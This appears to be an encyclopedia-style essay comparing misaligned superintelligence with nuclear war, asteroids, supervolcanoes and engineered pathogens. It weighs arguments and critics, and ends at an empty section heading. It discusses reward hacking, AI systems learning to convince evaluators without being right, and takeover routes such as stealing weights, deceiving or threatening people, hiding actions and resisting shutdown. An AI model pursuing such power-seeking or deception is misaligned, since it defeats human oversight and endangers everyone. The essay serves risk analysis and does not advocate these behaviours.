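# Misaligned superintelligence as a global and irreversible threat: the comparison with nuclear and natural risks

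## Terms and the argument in outline

A misaligned superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far surpasses the best human minds and pursues goals nobody meant it to have. Some researchers think it would be a danger unlike any humanity has faced, because it could harm everyone on Earth, act faster than people can respond, and leave no chance to correct the mistake. Others expect slower progress, visible failures in weaker systems along the way, and time for companies and governments to correct course.

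Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace the worry about AI back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines holding supremacy over the world, and to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who warned the public in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. The comparison with nuclear weapons is now routine. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, went further in September 2026: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Axios quoted both Coxon and Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, who considers an AI doomsday "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust."

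Coxon and LeCun may mean different things by "doomsday". According to Axios, some people use the word to mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

### Superintelligence, misalignment and catastrophe

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a set of them, far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) places it well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use a more demanding definition. They mean a system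 "smarter than humanity collectively", as quoted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review of the book.

A system that outperforms every individual expert could still lose a fight with eight billion people who have armies, laboratories and other AI systems. The ability to kill or disempower all humans is called decisive strategic advantage, and researchers disagree about whether great intelligence brings it. The argument does not require the system to be conscious. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that "supercapability" would be a better word than "superintelligence", because the argument requires only skill at tasks that are useful for gaining power.

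Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review from February 2026, gives the example of an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. The chatbot was misaligned because nobody wanted that output, but it was not capable of ruining anyone. According to the report's analysis, people lose control only if a system with a harmful tendency is also capable enough to undermine oversight and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Misuse is a separate problem because the system does what its user intended, for example by designing a weapon on request.

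A global catastrophe causes severe harm across most of the world, but humanity could still recover from it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides existential catastrophes into those that leave a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. Lock-in occurs when a state of the world, once reached, sustains itself indefinitely.

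Disempowerment means that humans survive but can no longer decide what happens to them. Counting this as an existential catastrophe requires a judgement about value. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes that judgement a separate premise, the last of six in his argument. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that if another kind of being displaced humans, the result need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the newcomers had the intelligence and sentience that make human lives matter. Carlsmith's concern is disempowerment imposed by systems that people have lost control over, and he does not assume that people should always keep power.

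### Why "global" and "irreversible" are separate properties

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard way of sorting these outcomes. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, arranged risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and by intensity, which he later called severity. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them for good. His examples fill a small grid:

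| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential catastrophe |

The scope of a harm and its permanence can vary independently. Genocide can permanently destroy a people while the rest of the world survives. In Bostrom's classification, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be an endurable global harm, because humanity could eventually recover even though the empire would be extremely horrible and fatal for many of its victims. An AI cyberattack that shut down every power grid on Earth for a month would also be global but not permanent. Evidence that an AI system could reach every country is therefore not evidence that the damage would last.

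Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the scheme. He extended scope to "pan-generational", meaning that a harm affects almost all future generations, and defined an existential risk as one with pan-generational scope and "crushing" severity. This version suits his aim of showing how much value an existential catastrophe would destroy. It is less helpful for comparing AI with asteroids and nuclear war, because it treats permanence as a kind of scope, while the 2002 grid separates how widely a harm spreads from whether recovery is possible. Both versions treat probability as a third dimension, so a risk can rank worst on scope and severity and still be very unlikely.

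### Three senses of "irreversible"

Extinction is irreversible because nobody survives to repair the harm. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that another intelligent species would evolve in the billion or so years that Earth may remain habitable. Extinction is also global, because a few surviving communities might eventually repopulate the planet. A disaster that kills nearly everyone therefore does not necessarily cause extinction. Vold and Harris distinguish catastrophes that kill everyone directly, and so must reach everyone, from those that lead to extinction indirectly, for instance by making land uninhabitable until people run out of what they need to live.

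Harm can also be irreversible when billions of people survive, if they lack the power to repair it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. Most of the damage was done earlier, when the regime became impossible to escape. An AI system could do the same kind of damage if it took control and people could not remove it.

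But powerlessness comes in degrees. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's next example, the regime leaves a slight chance of escape. If people do escape, the loss was not permanent, but it would be odd to say that no existential catastrophe had occurred. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the *expected* value of the future, meaning the total value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. On this definition, a takeover that cut the chance of a good future from 80 per cent to 2 per cent would be an existential catastrophe when it happened, even if people later escaped. Greaves adds that an observer shortly after such a takeover could not know for certain whether it was permanent. For the same reason, claims that a loss of control would be irreversible are claims about probability.

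In the third, looser sense, a disaster is irreversible if repair is possible but takes centuries. The word is reasonable for people alive at the time, since none of them would see the recovery completed, but it is wrong by Bostrom's standard. He expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse of civilisation, perhaps caused by a nuclear war, and he asks anyone who disagrees to explain what would prevent it. On his timescale, a delay of several million years is "brief". Two people can therefore agree that a nuclear war and an AI takeover would both be irreversible when one means that recovery would take many lifetimes and the other means that it would never happen.

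### Where unintended goals could come from

Saying that an AI system has a goal describes its behaviour. A chess engine defends its pieces, sets traps and wins, so it is convenient to say that it wants to win, whether or not it feels anything.

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals line by line. They start with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, run the system on a task, score the result, and let an algorithm change the weights so that the next result scores a little better. After enough rounds the system performs well. As Kraus explains, nobody can read the weights and work out what behaviour they will produce. Training selects for a high score, and a system can score highly without doing what the engineers wanted.

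Sometimes the score used to train an AI system is a poor measure of what its designers want. Bales and colleagues describe a system that engineers built to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded for collecting points. It steered the boat in circles, collecting points indefinitely, and did not win. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more worrying case, in which researchers trained AI systems on feedback about their answers. The systems became better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without becoming right more often.

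A correct score does not remove the problem, because several goals can produce the same behaviour during training. In another experiment the report describes, an AI agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same score, so training could not separate the two goals. A more powerful AI could depart further from the intended behaviour. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives the example of an AI that learned to win human approval and later finds that drugging people into expressing happiness works better.

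### Why most goals favour power

The second half of the case is that power can help a system achieve an unintended goal even if the goal doesn't mention power. Bales and colleagues use the example of a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it by paying for research assistants and computing time. Staying switched on would also help, since it can't prove theorems while it is off. The same reasoning applies to a wide variety of goals, though not to all of them (a system with the goal of doing nothing has little use for money). Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. The argument doesn't assume that the system hates humans. Rendall and colleagues are mainly concerned with harm as a by-product, such as when a system uses up resources that people need.

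Carlsmith argues that a capable AI system with a conflicting goal would work against the people trying to contain it. Radioactive contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or resist the cleanup.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal, however foolish, can go with any level of intelligence. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that general intelligence in the full sense includes reflecting on one's goals and revising them. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection. They give more weight to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that human intentions and training data will constrain the goals of future systems, so those goals will not be drawn at random from all possible goals. This objection is hard to dismiss because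 the boat and coin examples, which show that unintended goals arise, are only small failures in games. They leave open whether training a far more capable system would produce goals ambitious enough to make taking power worthwhile.

### The argument and its critics

Suppose, then, that someone builds a superintelligence and that it is misaligned. The claim that it would be a global and irreversible threat, different in kind from earlier ones, runs as follows:

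1. The harm would reach everyone.
2. It would outpace any human response.
3. Nobody could undo it.
4. Clear warning might not come first, or people might not heed it.
5. Therefore a misaligned superintelligence needs different treatment from nuclear and natural risks.

The conclusion depends on the premises above and on a comparison with other risks. If nuclear war or an asteroid impact had all the same features, AI would not be a special case.

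Some critics reject the argument's supposition, so they never reach its first premise. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people design AI systems and can design safe ones. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI does not need goals of the relevant kind. Kraus does not go that far, but he notes that engineers, unlike evolution, can pause the process, test the result and change it. He adds that they could use AI systems to help align later ones.

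Those who doubt that intelligence amounts to power reject premise 1. A misaligned system would have to steal its own weights, obtain weapons and defeat everyone who resisted. Kraus points out that defenders would have a chance to stop it at each step, using tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories, automated monitoring, and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents that have no interest in one system's victory.

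People who expect gradual progress dispute premise 2. They doubt there will be an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and so their own improvement. Improvements in intelligence might bring diminishing returns, and sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. If these objections are right, the argument is weaker but does not fail. Carlsmith puts less emphasis than other writers on very rapid change, or on a single system that comes to dominate the world, and his argument still leads to permanent disempowerment.

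Some critics dispute premise 3 because they expect more than one chance. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that safety work on weak systems will fail at the first critical try, the first time AI systems could take over if they chose to. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a clean break between systems that are safe to study and systems that are too powerful to stop. Without one, each generation could help make the next one safe. It is also uncertain whether a loss of control would be permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control to include scenarios in which regaining it would be extremely costly but possible, as well as those in which it would be impossible.

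Critics of premise 4 expect trouble to be visible early. Some experts think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Kraus expects job losses, deepfake scams and autonomous weapons to alarm the public long before a superintelligence exists, and he finds it implausible that governments would fail to respond to any of this. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity responds badly to shocks. Kraus remarks that such a sweeping claim would need a book of its own.

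LeCun's comparison with nuclear war is relevant to the conclusion. Someone could accept the first four points and still rank nuclear war first because they think it is much more likely.

All sides are arguing about systems that nobody has built yet. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that any existing kind of AI could kill everyone, and Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, call superintelligence "only a theoretical possibility", though a few researchers believe that AGI has already arrived. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that the systems of the day were not capable of causing loss of control, partly because AI agents failed on longer tasks. That reason is already weaker, because the length of task that agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months and at that pace would have more than doubled again by December. Today's agents provide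 evidence about how misalignment arises and how well people detect it, but they cannot show directly what a far more capable system would do.

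## How global and permanent natural disasters and nuclear war would be

Humans have no experience with superintelligence, but they have survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease throughout their existence, which suggests a limit to how dangerous natural disasters can be. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years and have been used in war only twice, so researchers who study nuclear war depend mostly on simulations.

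### What the survival record rules out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from a simple model. Suppose that natural hazards give humanity the same small chance of extinction, μ, every year. If T is the total lifespan of the species, the probability of surviving at least t years is

$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-\mu t}$$

Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving that long would be about 6 in 10 million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be about 10 per cent. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the true rate is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. If the 2-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo* counts, the yearly chance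 is probably below 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. Ord's guess for all natural risks together is close to that, at about 1 in 10,000 a century.

The 10 per cent is the share of species that would last 200,000 years if they faced a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 87,000, not the probability that humans face such a risk. The method is useful because it covers every natural hazard at once, including any that nobody has discovered.

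Only survivors can do this calculation, so an observation selection effect may bias the result. If a species needs a very long time to develop language, writing and science, then everyone who dates their own ancestors' fossils will find a long history, however dangerous the world is. The human record might therefore show only that our ancestors were lucky.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far survivorship bias could distort their result. In their simplest model, a species becomes capable of science by chance, at a constant rate. Even when they set that rate so low that the step would typically take billions of years, their near-certain upper limit on the extinction rate rose by a factor of only about 1.2. For example, if extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science after a million, nearly every species dies out first. The rare exceptions reach science unusually early,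 after roughly 1,000 years, so they also have short histories. Humanity's history of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence that the extinction rate is low.

The reply fails if science always takes 200,000 years to develop, because then every observer has at least that much history whatever the risk. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" considers this implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing does not look fixed. The paper also checks its limit of 1 in 87,000 a year against evidence that depends much less on human survival. Even a high estimate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is far below that limit. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about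 one every 30 million years.

This limit applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, so it does not cover new technologies such as nuclear weapons. The record since 1945 is too short to provide a useful limit for them, and there is no record for superintelligence. Even if nuclear weapons had carried a 1 per cent chance of human extinction every year, humanity would still have had a 44 per cent chance of surviving to 2026.

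A yearly rate may also be the wrong measure for AI risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which accumulate the longer humanity is exposed to them, and step risks, which come with a single event. Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks. McAleese treats the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk, because most of the danger would arrive during that transition or soon after it. Surviving a century without superintelligence is therefore little evidence of whether we would survive its arrival.

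### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Asteroids at least 1 kilometre across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and those at least 5 kilometres across about once every 6 million, according to estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected. The smaller ones would do enormous damage but probably not cause extinction. The larger ones could throw up enough dust to disrupt photosynthesis around the world.

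Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead. They have found more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids that are at least 1 kilometre wide, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Deflection has been tested once, in 2022, when NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour. Comets from the outer solar system are harder to deal with because astronomers might have only a few years' warning or less.

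Supervolcanoes are less predictable. One estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once every 1.1 million years, and another is that they happen once every 17,000 years. If the second estimate is right, our species has lived through about a dozen. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years happened 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped humans out, but archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Nobody can stop such an eruption, but people could store food and prepare to grow more in the cold.

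Neither hazard reacts to countermeasures, whereas a misaligned AI would, according to Carlsmith. An asteroid, for example, will not change course because engineers have built a spacecraft to deflect it, so a method that works in tests should keep working.

### From explosions to famine

A large impact or eruption harms people on the other side of the world mainly by darkening the sky. Nuclear war might do the same. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, covers the process from the first explosion to the effects on society.

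The heat from a nuclear detonation can ignite materials kilometres away, and the shock wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires. With enough fuel and the right weather, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air carries soot upwards. The soot's effect depends on how high it rises. Rain and settling remove it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can last for years and spread around the globe, blocking sunlight and cooling the land below. Rainfall patterns would change within two weeks. The oceans would cool more slowly than the land, and temperatures might take decades to recover after the smoke had gone.

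In 2022 a team of ten climate, crop and fishery researchers, two of them at Rutgers University, estimated what this would do to the food supply. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes. They used the simulated temperature, rainfall and sunlight to drive a model of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and ran a separate model for ocean fisheries. Then they counted the calories that each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten the food in storage, if countries stopped trading food. Three of the scenarios give a sense of the range:

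| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest simulated nuclear war, temperatures over farmland fell by as much as 14.8°C. In the last ice age, the world was on average about 5°C cooler than now. Calories from crops fell by around 90 per cent after three to four years. Australia was an exception, with wheat growing about as well as before the war or better.

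The last column of the table depends heavily on how people behave. It assumes that trade stops and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. It also assumes that each country gives as many people as it can the minimum they need to survive, and gives the rest nothing. If instead people shared food equally across the world, ate all the crops now used as animal feed and wasted no food at home, ordinary farming and fishing could feed everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot in the air, but not with 150 million tonnes.

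Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, argues that nothing in physics or current technology would prevent humanity from producing enough food after a nuclear war. People could move crops to warmer places, build greenhouses, farm seaweed or grow protein in bioreactors. Models suggest that these measures, combined with continued trade, could prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths. Jehn, who wrote the piece with help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which researches such foods, acknowledges that trade is the weak point because nobody has a clear plan for keeping it going after a nuclear war. During the rice crisis of 2007–2008, a far smaller shock, fears of shortage were enough to disrupt trade.

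A nuclear war would disrupt more than food. Participants at Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) stressed that supply chains are so closely connected that one failure could set off others. The soot would also damage the ozone layer, making sunlight dangerous when it returned. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) describes simulations of a war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot. The smoke blocks ultraviolet light at first, but six to ten years later the ultraviolet index in the tropics exceeds 35, compared with the World Health Organization's threshold of 11 for "extreme".

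A nuclear war between a few countries could be a global catastrophe, because even a country that neither fought nor was targeted could lose most of its harvest.

### The dispute over soot

All of these estimates depend on how much soot would reach the stratosphere, and researchers disagree about the amount. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups that studied a regional war. Researchers from the National Center for Atmospheric Research, the University of Colorado and Rutgers concluded that it would cause a global nuclear winter, while a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, concluded that it would not. They disagreed because they made different assumptions about the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an attack on a dense city.

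The climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel on the ground, had winds that were too strong, left out the heat that clouds release as they form (which helps smoke rise), and stopped too soon. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team ran more simulations with a range of fuel loads. They said that their winds, at 2.4 metres a second, were weak enough for a firestorm. They accepted that there was more work to do on clouds.

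A later study from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, suggests that both groups could be right about different cities. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* combined a model of individual fire plumes with a model of the global climate. ZME Science reported that fires in suburbs had little or no effect on the climate, while fires in dense urban areas could cause three times as much cooling as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Much of the dispute is about how much there is to burn in a modern city. The National Academies found that researchers know less about this than about the fuel in forests and countryside, and that old city fires may be a poor guide because building materials have changed.

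Recent wildfires have shown that sunlight can heat smoke in the stratosphere and lift it higher. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019–2020 rose this way and circled the world for months. But those fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the smallest scenario in the table has 250 times as much, so they cannot show that burning cities would produce millions of tonnes.

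Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists have tended to divide by employer since the 1980s. Those at universities and civilian agencies generally predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories play it down. Ross suspects the laboratories of having an interest in the answer, because a first strike is less useful if the resulting cooling would starve the country that launched it. That is a good reason to check their work, but not evidence that it is wrong. Jehn complains that the Los Alamos data and code are not easily available. A small number of researchers have produced most of the alarming studies, and many of these use the same underlying simulations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers would suggest.

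The Los Alamos result for a regional war does not refute the 150-million-tonne scenario, because thousands of larger weapons would start far more fires. But the scenario's 4,400 detonations is a high number. The largest of the National Academies' scenarios has 2,000 warheads, and the committee thought a country was more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. A United Nations panel is now reviewing the whole subject and will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

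### Why most analysts expect survivors

Killing most people is much easier than killing everyone. *Extinction of the human species* explains that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the many environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Even the worst scenario in the table leaves food for more than a billion people. Places such as New Zealand are far from likely targets and would cool less than the northern continents. Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on a 2007 simulation of nuclear winter, guessed that the chance of 150 million tonnes of soot causing human extinction was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

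In 2024 an analyst who does contract work for ALLFED, but was giving a personal view, went much lower still. The analyst put the risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion a year, partly by multiplying three probabilities:

- a 1.31 per cent chance each year that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war;
- a 4.22 per cent chance, if that happens, that the world can no longer produce enough calories;
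- a one in a million chance, if that happens, that humans die out.

The product is about 6 in 10 billion. The analyst then took the geometric mean of this and an even smaller estimate based on the history of deaths in war. On the dispute over soot, the analyst gave equal weight to estimates derived from the Los Alamos and the Rutgers–Colorado research, which differ by a factor of nearly 70.

The third probability affects the result most and has the weakest support. It is based on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. One critic objected that this gives the risk in an ordinary year, and that the calculation should use the risk during a worldwide famine. The analyst replied that humans normally produce far more food than they need, so it would take a famine to make them as vulnerable as an ordinary mammal. That may be right, but it is a guess, because no one has observed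 a worldwide famine.

Another critic thought that no model of something so poorly understood could justify such a low number. The critic argued that if there is even a 10 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong and the true risk is above 1 in 100,000 a year, we should put the risk at 1 in a million a year or more, however low the model's estimate. The analyst replied that complexity alone does not make an outcome likely, and gave the example of a human growing ten metres tall. The critic pointed out that we have seen billions of humans grow but never a full nuclear war.

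The critic has the stronger argument, and 6 in a trillion is too low to use as betting odds. But extinction remains unlikely even after correcting the weakest step. With Oman's higher guess in place of the one in a million, the three probabilities multiply to about 1 in 18 million a year. The risk of extinction from nuclear war would be large only if survivors failed to recover or the war led to some other disaster.

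### Whether recovery could fail

Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild after a collapse of civilisation, and there are reasons to agree. Survivors would have books, tools and seeds, and the soot would clear within about a decade. But they would rebuild in bad conditions. Wrecked industries would produce less fertiliser and pesticide, so harvests would suffer even where the weather allowed farming. Jehn cites research suggesting that deeper frost in the ground could disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere, and a study that predicts a mass extinction of other species. Most climate simulations end after 15 to 20 years, but the National Academies mention that extra snow and ice could reflect sunlight and keep the planet cold for much longer.

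These are reasons to expect a slower recovery, and a recovery that took centuries would be irreversible only in the loose sense. Nobody has identified a physical effect of nuclear war that would clearly stop survivors from ever rebuilding. But there has been so little research on the long-term effects that this is not very reassuring.

Lasting political damage may be a more serious possibility. One critic of the 6-in-a-trillion estimate agreed that nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly, but thought the calculation left out most of the danger. A war that destroyed the economies of Russia and the NATO countries could end much of today's international cooperation and leave an authoritarian state dominant. If powerful AI then arrived, that state might use it to make its rule permanent. The war could also lead governments to release biological weapons, and it could destroy the hospitals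 and laboratories needed to respond.

The analyst replied, correctly, that there has been little research on how likely such a lock-in is. In this scenario, the survivors of the bombs and famine could in principle recover, but an entrenched government stops them, so the war alone does not make the damage permanent. Such a government resembles the inescapable regime that Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined, so nuclear risk and AI risk are not completely separate.

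### Hazards that copy themselves

Natural disasters and nuclear war lose their destructive force over time. Dust settles, soot falls out of the sky, and a missile can destroy only one set of targets. Pathogens, however, reproduce, so they challenge the claim that only AI could spread everywhere and resist attempts to remove it more strongly than nuclear war does.

The survival limit applies to natural disease, although aircraft can now carry an infection around the world in a day. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would have to make natural disease at least 14 times more dangerous, and perhaps 870 times, for it to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. The limit does not apply to engineered pathogens. Natural selection does not favour a germ that kills all its hosts, but a person designing a weapon might try to combine easy transmission, a long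 delay before symptoms and a high death rate, or might release several diseases at once.

It would be difficult for a pandemic to reach everyone. In 1918 a strict quarantine kept the influenza pandemic out of American Samoa, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. A disease that spreads worldwide also doesn't have to be permanent. Smallpox killed people on every inhabited continent, but vaccination campaigns eradicated it in the 1970s.

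Mirror bacteria might cause more global and more permanent harm. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed versions, like gloves, and living things nearly always use the same version of each. Their proteins, for example, consist of left-handed amino acids. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Nobody has built one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror life themselves, warned against doing so in the journal *Science*.

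Immune systems recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules, as do the viruses that kill bacteria in the wild. Much of this recognition might not work on a mirror bacterium. The bacterium would struggle to digest many natural nutrients because they have the wrong handedness, but the scientists thought it could find enough others to grow. They feared that it could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water until no one could remove it. They expected that building one would take at least another decade, so there is time to decide against it.

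If those fears are right, AI is not the only technology that could do global and irreversible harm after a single mistake. The argument for caution is also much the same. People would have to get the technology right before its first release, relying on theory and partial experiments because a full experiment would cause the catastrophe. The potential for global and permanent harm is therefore not enough to show that AI is a unique danger.

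Bacteria still differ from a misaligned superintelligence in two ways. They can evolve resistance to a drug, but only by trial and error after they meet it, whereas a superintelligence might read about a countermeasure while it is in development and persuade someone to cancel the programme. Bacteria also cannot govern, so any survivors would still make their own decisions. Biology could therefore cause extinction or collapse, but not disempowerment.

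## Whether a misaligned superintelligence could reach everyone

The quarantine that protected American Samoa from influenza in 1918 worked because a virus cannot look for another way in. A human enemy could have bribed an official, landed at night or waited for the quarantine to end.

Hazards such as asteroids, eruptions and epidemics do the most damage where they start or where wind, water and travellers carry them, and they miss some places by luck. An adversary, such as a misaligned superintelligence, could find out who survived and why, and then try something else.

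A misaligned AI system would be an adversary, and Carlsmith suggests it might be harder to deter than a human one. Nuclear deterrence depends on knowing where to strike back, and software with backup copies in many places has no single location to target. Diseases would also not affect it. On the other hand, people have an advantage because they built most of the world's infrastructure for their own use. Unlike an asteroid, an adversary with a goal can also be bought off or lose interest.

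### What would give an AI system reach

Software is easy to copy, and copies of one system might share information and coordinate better than any human organisation. But each copy needs computing hardware, which the system would have to buy, rent or steal. Carlsmith lists eleven possible sources of power and names similar constraints on about half of them, including hacking, money and new technology. He concludes that going from seeking power to getting it is "non-trivial", especially on a large scale.

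Networks could carry an attack across borders. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical analogies for AI risks, gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that physically damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings. But its makers designed it for one kind of equipment. To reach everyone, an attacker would have to defeat many different systems, some of them offline, while defenders responded with AI tools of their own.

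A misaligned superintelligence could get people to do physical work it couldn't do itself by paying them, making them promises, deceiving them or threatening them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word. Some users treated the assistant as an authority. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so one system can hold private conversations with more people than any human persuader could. However, the users in the study had asked for advice, and sending a message that an AI wrote is very different from helping it take over.

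Control of machines would give an AI system more power as people automated more. A factory, laboratory or weapon is easier for it to take over if it runs without staff. New inventions could extend the system's reach further, but science often requires experiments, and factories take time to build. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, points out that even a brilliant plan may depend on physical things that do not exist yet, which gives people time to interfere.

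Today's systems fall short in several of these respects. In September 2026 Axios reported that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

### "We'd Lose"

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would overcome all these obstacles. Their thesis in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." In the chapter "We'd Lose", they defend the claim that a superintelligence would win against humanity, and they respond to the objection that a program inside a computer cannot threaten anyone.

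*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers two main analogies for a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence. A modern army would easily defeat an army from the 1800s, and humans dominate every other animal so completely that they must make an effort not to wipe out species by accident. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, considers this the book's strongest section and adds an analogy from parenthood. A five-year-old who has been playing with superglue may not realise that the glue on their hands gives them away. A much worse planner cannot tell which parts of a plan a better planner will see through. So if people cannot think of a way for a superintelligence to win, that is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

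The analogies are less convincing about how a superintelligence would get started. Soldiers in 1800 were no less intelligent than soldiers today. A modern army would beat them because its weapons took two centuries of science and industry to produce. A new superintelligence would have no weapons. Parents also have advantages over their children besides intelligence, since they own the house and control the money.

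The comparison with animals has a similar weakness. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human dominance required culture and technology as well as intelligence. People can also influence the AI systems they build, while chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

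A superintelligence could use what humans have already built rather than having to invent everything from scratch. The Argument doubts that people would keep it contained even if security experts devised a perfect plan, because people already copy AI-written code and run it without supervision. But according to the same review, Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue in their book for the assumption that a superintelligence must have long-term goals, rather than simply being very good at answering questions. Kraus, writing in Lawfare, says the book also leaves open whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.

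### Carlsmith's six premises

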